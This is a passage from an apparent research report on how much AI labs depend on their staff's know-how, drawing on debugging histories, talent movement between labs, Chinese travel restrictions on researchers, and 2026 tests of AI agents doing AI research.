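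Engineers write much of this know-how into software, such as programs that detect a faulty server, remove it and restart the job. They also keep runbooks, step-by-step instructions for staff on duty. The software and runbooks would survive an attack if the lab had copies elsewhere. But some of what engineers know is about particular equipment, such as which network switches drop data, which batch of servers overheats, and how often a new type of chip miscalculates. If an attack destroyed the equipment, that knowledge would lose most of its value even if everyone who had it survived.

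The replacement equipment would have unfamiliar faults of its own. Hamamoto reports that OpenAI runs so many chips that it sees types of failure the manufacturers have never seen. A lab with a rebuilt data center would probably go through another early period of frequent failures like the one at the start of the GPT-4.5 run. Experienced staff could not avoid this period, but they should get through it faster than newcomers because they know what to measure and how to isolate a fault.

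Replacing the software can be disruptive too. AuroraGPT is a project to train models on Aurora, an American government supercomputer. Its reference run trained a model with 2 billion weights on about 7.8 trillion tokens, using 3,072 chips. According to sam.onl (2026), the team later switched training software while keeping the data and scale the same, and had to deal with what broke. The model was small by current standards, and the team still had its machine, data and people. A lab rebuilding with whatever chips it could buy might have to change hardware and software at once.

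### Debugging

Training software almost always contains bugs when a large run starts, and OpenAI's staff said they expect them. Many cause failures only once training is under way. In *L4*, 74.1 percent of the failures occurred during the repeated training steps, after the job had started up successfully. Reading the code carefully beforehand would probably not have prevented most of these failures, because many came from hardware.

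The best-known bug in the GPT-4.5 run was in torch.sum, a function that adds up a list of numbers in PyTorch, a free software library that much of the AI field uses. The first sign was a crash that happened only once every hundred or every thousand steps. Engineers could have restarted from a checkpoint each time, but they had a rule against leaving unexplained crashes in a run. They were also dealing with several other faults that looked unrelated.

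The engineers first had to work out what kind of fault it was. OpenAI had built monitoring tools to help staff distinguish broken hardware and corrupted data from errors in the training method or the code. According to Hamamoto, the engineers suspected the complicated programs OpenAI had written to get the most out of its chips. This was reasonable, because few people had tested those programs, while many had used PyTorch. The team voted on the most likely explanation, and the correct one got the fewest votes.

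OpenAI used PyTorch's standard functions only for minor operations where speed hardly mattered. Someone checked rarely used paths in the code and found one in torch.sum that the GPT-4.5 run triggered but most users never would. Hamamoto reports that with certain patterns of data, the function tried to use the wrong part of memory. After engineers corrected the line, the crashes stopped, and so did the other faults, which had all had the same cause.

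This story is mixed evidence of how much skill frontier training requires, although it is often told as proof that it requires a great deal. The experts collectively ranked the right answer last. Persistence, access to the source code and a willingness to check something that seemed too simple to be wrong solved the problem, and a patient newcomer might have had all three. But a newcomer might also have accepted a crash every thousand steps as normal, and OpenAI's experience showed most clearly in its decision to keep looking.

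Watching the loss seems to depend more on practice. One speaker compared interpreting the noisy measurements from a run to "reading tea leaves". The team said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, and that a lower figure would mean they weren't looking closely enough. This judgment would be hard to write down as a rule, because a rule strict enough to catch every real problem would also keep stopping healthy runs. Old loss curves, labelled with what happened next, would help train new staff, and a lab could easily keep copies.

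OpenAI has published a more complete record of a different bug, which affected a data service behind ChatGPT rather than a training run but required a similar investigation. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes programs that crashed when a function finished and sent the computer to an address that contained no code. Engineers studied a few crashes in great depth but couldn't find the cause, because strong evidence contradicted every explanation. They had ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine.

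The team investigating the crashes made progress when it began studying all of them together instead of one at a time. ChatGPT wrote a script to classify every crash from the previous year, and two patterns appeared. One group of crashes came from one physical machine whose processor was making arithmetic errors. The other came from an 18-year-old bug in a free library called GNU libunwind. If a routine signal arrived between two particular instructions, it could overwrite the address the program needed next.

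That gap lasted about a ten-billionth of a second, and the engineers at first thought it was too short to matter, so they estimated how often it would cause a crash. A signal arrived every hundredth of a second, which gave each vulnerable operation a chance of failure of

10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸

An overloaded machine performed about 10,000 such operations a second, so it would crash roughly once every 10,000 seconds, or a little under three hours. Across all of OpenAI's machines, that rate was more than enough to explain the crashes.

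Anyone who reads Bronson's account learns the symptom, the cause and the fix. Most engineers don't need to read it, because OpenAI sent a correction to the library's maintainers, and anyone who installs a corrected version gets the fix. The corrected library is like the machine that replaced the technician with golden hands in biology laboratories. The know-how now exists outside OpenAI and would survive even if the company lost all its files and employees.

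Readers also learn the general method of gathering all the cases before explaining any of them, but they would still have to work out for themselves when to use it. The engineers spent days on a single crash because they assumed that all the crashes had one cause, and nothing in the data gave them a reason to drop that assumption. Bronson writes that the team updated its runbooks and its "mental models" afterwards. A new engineer who reads the runbook will learn to consider a faulty processor, but the possibility probably won't come to mind as quickly as it does for someone who lost a week by dismissing it.

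The public record of the torch.sum bug is much less detailed. It omits which tests ruled out the other suspected causes and how long the search took. OpenAI's internal records may well include both. They would be more useful to a team trying to rebuild than the corrected line of code, which prevents only one fault, because a history of the search could help the team find the next fault faster.

### Hundreds of people for a new model, ten for an old one

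OpenAI's conversation about GPT-4.5 produced two staffing figures that seem to contradict each other. The company's chief executive said the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. But when he asked what it would take to build GPT-4 again, a member of the team estimated five to ten people. (Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* gives the larger figure as the staff needed for GPT-4, but in the words that Deciphr AI quotes it refers to GPT-4.5.)

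The second figure is low because OpenAI had already done most of the research. The speaker based it on GPT-4o, a model about as capable as GPT-4 that the company had trained using much of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research. Training GPT-4o had taken far fewer people. A colleague added that knowing something is possible is "a huge cheat code". The three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment also had this advantage.

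The first staffing plans for Los Alamos were too low, but those planners were guessing about work nobody had done, while OpenAI's staff were describing something they had recently come close to doing. Interconnects provides some independent support for the idea that repeating work takes fewer people. Tülu 3 had more than 20 authors, yet a member of the team thought two to four engineers could apply its methods once they were public. The same writer suggests, as a rule of thumb, that advancing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

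The estimate of five to ten people assumes they would have working code, enough compute and recent experience. It covers only the staff for the run itself, not the people who build the data center, repair the machines, and maintain the software that all of OpenAI's projects share. After an attack on its data centers, a lab with good backups might still have the code and the experience, but not the compute. A shortage of chips would probably limit its retraining of an old model long before a shortage of experts did.

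The estimate also doesn't apply to just any ten people on the payroll. Ten people who had all worked on data, for example, wouldn't know how to fix a network fault. Interconnects advises labs to avoid leaving information with only one person or team, but concedes that this is in many ways inevitable because the best employees hold so much know-how. A lab that lost some of its staff along with its facilities might find that the remaining staff's knowledge overlapped in some areas and had gaps in others.

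To train GPT-4.5, OpenAI needed new software for several clusters, new trials at each scale and months of repairs during the run, none of which it could have copied from GPT-4's files. A lab building a new frontier model after a long interruption would have to do the same kind of work on unfamiliar machines, and would also need some time to get going. Tülu 3 was a small project whose staff had lost nothing, yet Interconnects estimates that it would have taken about a month less, out of four or so, if the team had been working on the same problem all year.

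Even a lab that has lost nothing can fail at a new model. The Information reported that OpenAI scrapped a model code-named Arrakis in mid-2023 because it didn't run as efficiently as the company had expected. OpenAI had recently finished GPT-4 and still had its staff, code and chips. If a rebuilt lab's first new model disappointed, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the lab had lost important know-how or had a setback that could also happen to an intact lab.

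## How many people hold the know-how, and what happened when they moved

OpenAI's staff thought five to ten of their own people could train GPT-4 again. Journalists and executives more often estimate how many people worldwide could build a frontier model, usually putting the number at a few hundred. If they are right, a lab that lost its data centers but kept its researchers would still have know-how it couldn't quickly buy. But researchers can leave, and they have moved between labs often enough since 2020 to give some evidence of how much know-how moves with them.

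### Where the "few hundred" figure comes from

In 2024, people were already saying that few people knew how to develop cutting-edge large models. Efrati wrote in *The Talent Battle Behind Musk’s Feud With OpenAI* that everyone with this expertise would just about fit on the bleachers of a high school gym, which could mean a few hundred people or a couple of thousand. An executive at Databricks, an American data and AI company, put the number at "only a couple hundred people in the world", a remark that TheBlaze later repeated.

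In May 2025 Reuters asked eight sources how many people hold the know-how. Its report, carried by the Gulf Times, gave a range from a few dozen to around a thousand. That range is so wide that the sources can hardly have been counting the same people. Mealha (2026) wrote in the Euronews article *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* that perhaps only a few hundred people could build frontier systems at scale.

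None of these estimates comes with a method or a criterion for who counts. The figure also stayed about the same from 2024 to 2026, when a real count would have risen because more organisations were training large models and each run gave more people experience. "A few hundred" seems to mean "very few", and it spread because it explained how much labs were willing to pay.

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers from its rivals, and the rivals bid to keep them. Fortune (2025) reported that some top OpenAI researchers could earn more than $10 million a year. That is about 18 times the average that Reuters gave for top engineers at big technology companies, $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares. One Meta package reportedly included bonuses worth $1.5 billion (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*). According to Axios' *Wizards, not workers, win AI's talent lottery* (2025),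 offers on this scale went only to the "tiny handful" who had built the largest models.

A lab may pay a researcher highly even if it could survive without them. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and one researcher's advice lets it get 1 percent more out of those chips. The advice is worth about $100 million a year to the lab, even if the next-best candidate could have kept everything running. Pay therefore reflects how much compute a good decision affects, as well as how few people can make one. So a researcher would be worth much less to a lab that had lost its chips, but just as much as before to a rival that still had them.

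Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reproduces a June 2025 Wall Street Journal passage in which a researcher speaks of "tribal knowledge" that outsiders would find almost impossible to replicate. According to the same passage, researchers from rival labs had lived together in group houses and discussed papers there. As with the TEA laser, such knowledge is hard to copy from files but spreads through personal contact, so a single lab may not keep it to itself for long.

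The Databricks executive told The Verge (2024) that the number of people who can build and manage training infrastructure was growing, but that top researchers, the ones with the next big idea, remained very rare. A lab that wanted only to regain its old level after an attack would mostly need infrastructure people, while one that wanted to overtake a rival would also need top researchers.

### What can be counted

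Author lists are the most obvious way to count the people who hold the know-how. The paper that introduced GPT-3 in 2020 had 31 authors. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited about 280 people. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, listed about 200 in its December 2024 report on V3, and Google listed more than 3,000 in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5.

The lists can't be compared directly, because each organisation used its own criteria for credit. OpenAI's list included people who had handled legal work and finance, and DeepSeek's included data annotators and business staff. But OpenAI also sorted its contributors by task, and only a small part of the 280 appeared under "training run babysitting", which meant watching a run and stepping in when something went wrong. The growth from 31 to 280 in three years probably came mainly from the wider range of work, including safety testing and the launch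 of a commercial product, and less from having more people who could run the training.

Staff totals give only a very loose upper limit on how many people hold the know-how. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023 and more than 3,000 by mid-2025, but many of the newcomers worked in sales, support or product design.

Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, mapped how jobs, research collaborations and investments connect about 60 people in leading roles to about 40 organisations. OpenAI is at the centre of the network, with more arrivals and departures than any other organisation. It had drawn heavily on Google Brain, a research group they call the main training ground for the field between 2013 and 2022. Fletcher and Khan conclude that the ecosystem is small, dense and insular.

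The map is good evidence that the leading labs have common origins, but it can't show how many people hold the know-how. Fletcher and Khan chose people with prominent roles, so an engineer who knows why a cluster keeps failing would not appear unless they had also founded a company. A map limited to prominent people would look small and dense even if many others had the know-how.

Much of the disagreement over numbers disappears once the question specifies whom to count. One group is the people who have led a frontier run, meaning they made its main technical decisions. Suppose ten labs have each completed four such runs, with ten leaders per run, and half the leaders of each later run were new. Each lab would then have produced 10 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 25 leaders, for a total of 250. The inputs are guesses, but the estimate makes "a few hundred" believable for this group.

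Many more people could lead a run with help, because they have worked closely on some part of one and could consult colleagues or good records about the rest. If each of the ten labs had 150 such people, which the GPT-4 list makes plausible, there would be 1,500, not counting those who have left for universities, chip makers or smaller companies. A lab needs far more people at one time to build a new model than to repeat an old one, but most of them don't need to have led anything.

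A country with several frontier labs therefore probably has far more people who could lead a training run than one surviving project would need. A country with a single lab has far fewer to spare, and the number depends on how widely that lab has spread its skills among its staff.

### Why a headcount does not measure fragility

Consider two labs that each employ 200 people and need 40 separate skills. In the first lab, five people hold each skill. In the second, ten of the skills have only one holder each, while the other 190 employees share the remaining 30. Assume that each employee has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, and that people decide independently. The chance that a lab loses a skill with *k* holders is

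0.2*ᵏ*

For a skill with one holder that is 20 percent, and for a skill with five it is 0.03 percent. The first lab has a chance of about 1.3 percent of losing any of its 40 skills in a year. For the second lab the chance is at least

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

or 89 percent, with exactly the same headcount. Losing a skill need not be a disaster if someone can relearn it from the files in a week. If nobody can, one ordinary resignation may hold up a lab more than the departure of twenty people whose colleagues knew the same things.

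The assumption of independence understates the first lab's risk, because researchers often leave together. Five people who share a skill may all go at once if they are close and unhappy with the same manager. Between December 2020 and February 2021, according to Fletcher and Khan, a group of senior staff left OpenAI over its approach to safety and founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study lists eight of them, including people who had worked on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale. From October 2024, a group of seven who together had been responsible for much of GPT-4o's post-training left to form Thinking Machines Lab.

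OpenAI lost some of its most experienced people in both departures but kept its facilities, and it remained a leading lab. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about a year and a half after Anthropic's founders left, and released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 within a year of losing the Thinking Machines group. Either enough of the remaining staff already had the necessary skills, or they learned them quickly with the help of the files, the working systems and a great deal of compute. Outsiders can't tell how much faster OpenAI would have progressed if everyone had stayed.

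Resignations are also less disruptive than sudden losses, because people who resign usually give notice, can write handover notes, and sometimes come back. Three members of the Thinking Machines group returned to OpenAI together in January 2026, after about 15 months away.

### New and rebuilt labs

Labs that started from nothing or rebuilt their teams are the closest available comparison to a lab that has to start again. This is a natural experiment, because the labs' conditions differed without any researcher arranging it. The table shows how long each lab took from its start to produce its first model that outsiders widely ranked alongside the best available at the time. People disagree about which model that was, so the times could be off by half a year.

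| Lab | Start | Experienced staff | Compute | Time to a model near the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | Eight senior people from OpenAI | Cloud rental | About three years (first public model after two) |
| xAI | March 2023 | A small group, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Cloud rental, then its own cluster of 100,000 chips | About two years |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | Engineers from its parent company, few veterans of American labs | Its parent's stock of chips, then chips made for the Chinese market | About a year and a half |
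| Thinking Machines Lab | October 2024 | Seven senior people from OpenAI | Cloud rental, with Nvidia supplying more from 2026 | None in its first 15 months |
| Meta's superintelligence lab | June 2025 | Recruits from most rival labs, plus existing staff | Meta's own very large data centers | Still behind the leaders after a year |

Anthropic resembles the British bomb project after the war. Its founders had experience with the most advanced work in the field and had worked together, but they had to leave OpenAI's code, data and weights behind. They took about two years to release a model to the public and another year to match the best. A lack of know-how was probably not the main reason for the delay, because Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 but chose to hold it back, and for its first years it had much less money for compute than OpenAI or Google.

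Elon Musk's company xAI started with what looks like a weaker team, but about two years later, in February 2025, it released Grok 3, one of the leading models of the day. Fletcher and Khan judge that xAI's founders had no coherent shared research program, and they see little sign of new training methods in its models. Before training Grok 3, the company had assembled 100,000 chips in about four months. Money and chips seem to have made up for a lot of missing experience, at least in catching up with methods that others had already shown to work.

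DeepSeek was the fastest of the five, although it had the least contact with people who had trained frontier models elsewhere. It learned largely from published research, so its success is the best evidence in the table that newcomers can recover frontier know-how from explicit knowledge. The lab reported that the final run for V3 took under two months on 2,048 chips. The year and a half somewhat understates DeepSeek's preparation, because it grew out of a hedge fund whose engineers had been building AI clusters for years before 2023. The United States and China have accused each other of stealing AI models' capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A lab that trains its model on a rival model's answers needs less know-how of its own, but it needs the rival's model to be running.

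Meta already had chips, money, code and thousands of engineers, but AI News reported that its new lab followed management struggles, staff turnover and disappointing releases. IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* describes plans for clusters that would draw several gigawatts of power. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that rebuilding a team from scratch had caused short-term setbacks, which Meta had finally overcome. The firm thought that Meta had the best chance of catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and might pass Google within six months. This forecast implies that Meta had not yet caught up. Of the five cases, Meta's comes closest to separating the effect of the team from that of the facilities, and it suggests that assembling a team of experts can take about a year even if nothing else is lacking.

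Thinking Machines Lab had the opposite problem. On paper its founders were perhaps the most experienced group in the table, and investors gave it $2 billion in 2025. That October it released its first product, a service for adapting other organisations' open models. In March 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it was investing in the lab and supplying it with computing infrastructure. By then three of the founding group had returned to OpenAI and a fourth had joined Meta. A fifth left that summer. Fletcher and Khan mention early obstacles, better offers and OpenAI's greater resources as possible reasons for the returns to OpenAI, but could not determine which applied.

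The labs with more veterans were not consistently faster. The lab with the fewest was the quickest, and one of those with the most has lagged. Experience must still have some value, since labs that can measure its effects closely pay enormous sums for it, but experienced researchers evidently need a stable organisation and enough compute to produce a model. Five cases are too few to support a more exact conclusion. Regardless of their staff, the labs that started later could also read several more years of published research and buy better chips.

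The comparison overstates the prospects of a lab that has lost its data centers. Every lab in the table could buy or rent chips in peacetime from suppliers eager to sell, and the power was already on the grid. DeepSeek faced export controls, but it had stocked up before they took effect and could still buy weaker chips legally. If an attack had destroyed a large part of a country's AI chips, all the surviving labs would be bidding for the rest, and xAI's four months would be a poor guide to how long a new cluster would take.

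Survivorship bias also makes the times look too short. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are famous because they reached the frontier, while start-ups that ran out of money or sold themselves to a larger company rarely appear in such tables. Inflection, an American start-up, had raised more than $1 billion and had just announced a model that it said was close to GPT-4 when Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Five well-funded labs picked at random in 2021 or 2023 would have taken longer on average, and some would never have reached the frontier.

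The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because a lab that had lost only its facilities would still have its team and any files it had copied elsewhere. It would not have to spend a year hiring, as Meta did, or write its training software again, as Anthropic had to. The new labs' experience therefore suggests that a surviving team could be ready to train a competitive model well within two years of getting enough chips. It gives very little indication of how long the team would wait for the chips or how many of its members would still be there.

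### Whether researchers would stay without compute

Leading researchers change employers often, even in good times. Fletcher and Khan found that the founders of Anthropic had spent two to four years at OpenAI before they left, and that the Thinking Machines group had spent three to four on average. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Google had lost two prominent researchers to rivals the month before, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits had left soon after arriving. Researchers told Axios that besides money, they cared about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A lab without data centers could offer little of any of these.

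The usual ways of keeping staff would also become less effective. OpenAI has made counteroffers with retention bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more, according to Fortune. Shares give employees a reason to stay only while they are worth something, and an attack that destroyed the company's data centers would probably cut their value just when the company most needed its staff to stay. Google DeepMind has reportedly used contracts that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. Such contracts would delay moves to rivals, but many rebuilds would take longer than a year, and a lab with no revenue might struggle to keep paying people who weren't working.

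OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows how quickly a whole team could leave. The board dismissed the chief executive, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board gave way and nearly everyone stayed. The employees' main grievance was the dismissal, not a shortage of chips, and threatening to leave is easier than leaving. But Microsoft had the compute to put them to work, and a mass move could have preserved most of the team's working relationships while leaving OpenAI with very little.

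Higher turnover can reduce a lab's skills more than people might expect. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, 72 percent remain after the 18-month setback in the earlier example. If half leave each year, 35 percent remain. In the imaginary lab with 40 skills and five holders for each, the chance that all five holders of a given skill leave is about 0.2 percent at the lower rate and 11 percent at the higher one. The lab would probably keep every skill in the first case and lose four or five on average in the second. People who share a skill also tend to get the same offers, so actual losses would probably come in clusters.

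If an attack destroyed one company's data centers and spared the others, the company's researchers could join a domestic competitor and take much of their know-how with them, so the national program might suffer less than the company. This would not help if the attack had destroyed most of the country's AI chips, because the jobs with compute would then be abroad. The government might then fear losing its researchers to a rival country, as Germany lost many of its physicists after 1933. In wartime, patriotism and national service laws might keep people at home, but the peacetime labour market provides no evidence of how strong those influences would be.

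Chinese labs are now losing some of their access to compute without having been attacked. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced a new rule, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that American AI companies were also cracking down on tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. Experts expect the curbs to limit access to chips in the short term and give Beijing more reason to develop its own, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026). The restrictions are only weeks old, so it is too early to see whether researchers will leave the labs that run short. It will also be hard to tell whether those who stay do so by choice, because the most sought-after researchers may no longer be free to go abroad.

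### Limits on foreign travel by Chinese AI researchers

The restrictions began as advice. In early 2025 Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Timsina (2025) summarised for Reuters in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that a foreign government might detain executives as bargaining chips. There was no official ban at that point (GZERO Media, 2025).

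By 2026 the advice had become something closer to a permit system. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes senior researchers handing their passports to their employers, a practice that started at DeepSeek and spread to other private companies. In May, Nusca (2026) wrote in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that people doing advanced AI work at firms such as Alibaba needed official approval before going abroad. China had long imposed similar rules on academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies, but applying them to private AI firms was new. Officials had also acted in April against Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved to Singapore. They stopped its co-founders from leaving China and demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the company.

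*怕都跑去美國？*, an article by 黃 (2026) for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, reports that the latest extension of the restrictions requires the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives to get approval even for short trips. The article adds that this is not a complete ban, and that it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone under restriction. A researcher is much less likely to stay abroad if their children are at home, so the measure would make defection harder even on an approved trip.

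All three of these 2026 articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting, which is based on unnamed people familiar with the matter, so they count as one source. That source is probably well informed, since the details have stayed consistent from May to September. Nobody has published a list of the people affected or the criteria for choosing them.

A regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026 is much better documented, and some coverage has confused it with the informal permits. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mostly concerned safety warnings for travellers. Article 4, which Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives in Chinese and English, allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export control or technology trade rules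 in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Bans for other offences in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Under Article 6, the authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Asia Times (2026) interpreted the regulation as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how. That may well be one purpose, but the text requires a violation, and taking a job abroad is not automatically one. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, points out that the regulation does not generally require people to get approval before leaving. An AI researcher who has broken no rule is therefore more likely to face the informal permit system than Article 4. The difference between the two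 could narrow in practice. One political scientist told AFP that the authorities could define the offences loosely, and that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how far the powers reach.

If China lost its AI data centers, these controls would probably keep most of its leading researchers in the country. They would do less to keep a particular team together, since a researcher without a passport can still join another Chinese company, start a business or take up different work. The director of Carnegie China, a research center, argued in May that incentives matter more than coercion in retaining talent, and Nusca thought such measures could make it harder for Chinese firms to attract and keep top people.

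Travel limits also slow the flow of know-how into a country, because AI researchers pick up unwritten knowledge at conferences and in jobs abroad. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst in Singapore who expects elite researchers to keep finding ways across borders, while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," he said. A Chinese lab with plenty of compute can replace some of this unwritten knowledge by running its own experiments. A lab that had lost its chips would have to rely more on what its people could learn from others, and exit controls would prevent some of that learning.

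## Tests of whether AI systems can supply the know-how

Frontier labs now give much of their research work to AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. If agents are skilled enough, a lab that lost experienced people could replace some of them with software, and a team that survived intact could rebuild faster. In the second half of 2026, several groups tested how much of an AI researcher's work agents can do, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, a model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts, while in another, experts rejected everything the agents had produced.

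### Short tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35 percent, up from 13, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied even more by type of work, with agents completing 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

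The figure for monitoring is surprisingly high, given that OpenAI's own staff had compared this work to reading tea leaves. But much monitoring is probably routine, and an average doesn't show how agents handle the rare, ambiguous jump in the loss that calls for experience. Nor could a lab leave an agent in charge for long. If each task has a 79 percent chance of success and failures are independent, the chance of completing ten in a row is

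0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.09

OpenAI was also assessing its own products, and it had to estimate the success rates and the time a person would have needed. Its staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the sample probably leaves out work they thought the agents could not do. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company still describes humans as "central to AI development".

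### Choosing experiments

A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from coding. Its eight open-ended problems covered subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test described an experiment in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every trial, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the result. The first model then designed the next experiment, continuing until it had used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours had passed.

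Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. They then calculated

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach it

A model that needs 10 hours to match what an expert did in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied enormously from problem to problem. The model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months.

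The quality of the final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Newer models therefore need far less computation to reach a given result, but their gains in final quality are much smaller. A lab short of chips would benefit mainly from the reduced need for computation.

The transcripts also showed that Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely than the strongest human experts to mistake luck for progress. Those experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The problems also gave the model a quick and reliable score for each attempt, whereas frontier researchers usually have to devise their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four problems, the multipliers of the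 two models they tried roughly halved, in one case from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to rule out chance, but the lower figures may be closer to what a lab would get.

### Answering open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom, asking them to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and some rented chips to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the results as conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

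The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents showed poor judgment. They began with sensible hypotheses, close to those of the original researchers, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. The agents left more than half their budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

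Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI system had written the submissions. Still, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. Its agents chose their own questions and produced five complete papers, which AI reviewers rated low for novelty.

### Why the results differ

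Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current systems automate it. The three tests sampled different parts of this range.

| Test | Task | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research tasks delegated by staff | Completion without human help | 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Choice of experiments on eight problems | Chip time compared with the best expert attempt | 2.3 times as efficient |
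| Kirgis and colleagues | Two open research questions | Reviews by the original researchers | 2 and 1 out of 6 |

Differences between the models explain only part of the pattern. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in *TasteVal*, not far behind the best human experts. The problems there were tidy, and much the same skill was not enough on open ones.

Task length probably matters, since OpenAI's agents did worse on longer tasks, and the original researchers had spent months on the questions that Kirgis and colleagues used. An early mistake can also waste more time in a long project. In *TasteVal*, a failed idea immediately received a disappointing score. An agent that wrongly abandoned a promising hypothesis on its first day got no such feedback and could spend the rest of the week on a worse one.

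How the engineering work was divided explains less than one might expect. When Jaffe and Sherburn also had Opus 4.8 write its own code, its multiplier hardly changed. The agents Kirgis and colleagues studied failed despite sound engineering. But OpenAI's figure of 25 percent shows that some kinds of code remain difficult, and a lab that had to adapt its software to unfamiliar chips might have similar trouble.

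Whether a task demands new ideas probably matters too. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so a model could beat them without inventing anything. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did need new ideas, and both reviewers complained that their papers made no novel contribution. These results fit what AI researchers told Owen in *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), that engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas.

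AI systems could therefore help a lab much more to regain its old level than to overtake a rival. Someone retraining an old model has a recipe to follow and the old model's loss to compare against, and the work is mostly engineering and choosing between known options. The evidence will also date quickly because these abilities are improving rapidly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that they are becoming harder to measure.

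### Recovering unwritten rules

A lab can't easily replace someone if nobody knows exactly what that person knew. Language models might help by working out experts' unwritten rules from records of their decisions. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, conversations in which a pupil had made a mistake, along with replies from novice and expert tutors. The model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these steps with a three-step guide that an earlier team had developed by interviewing expert tutors.

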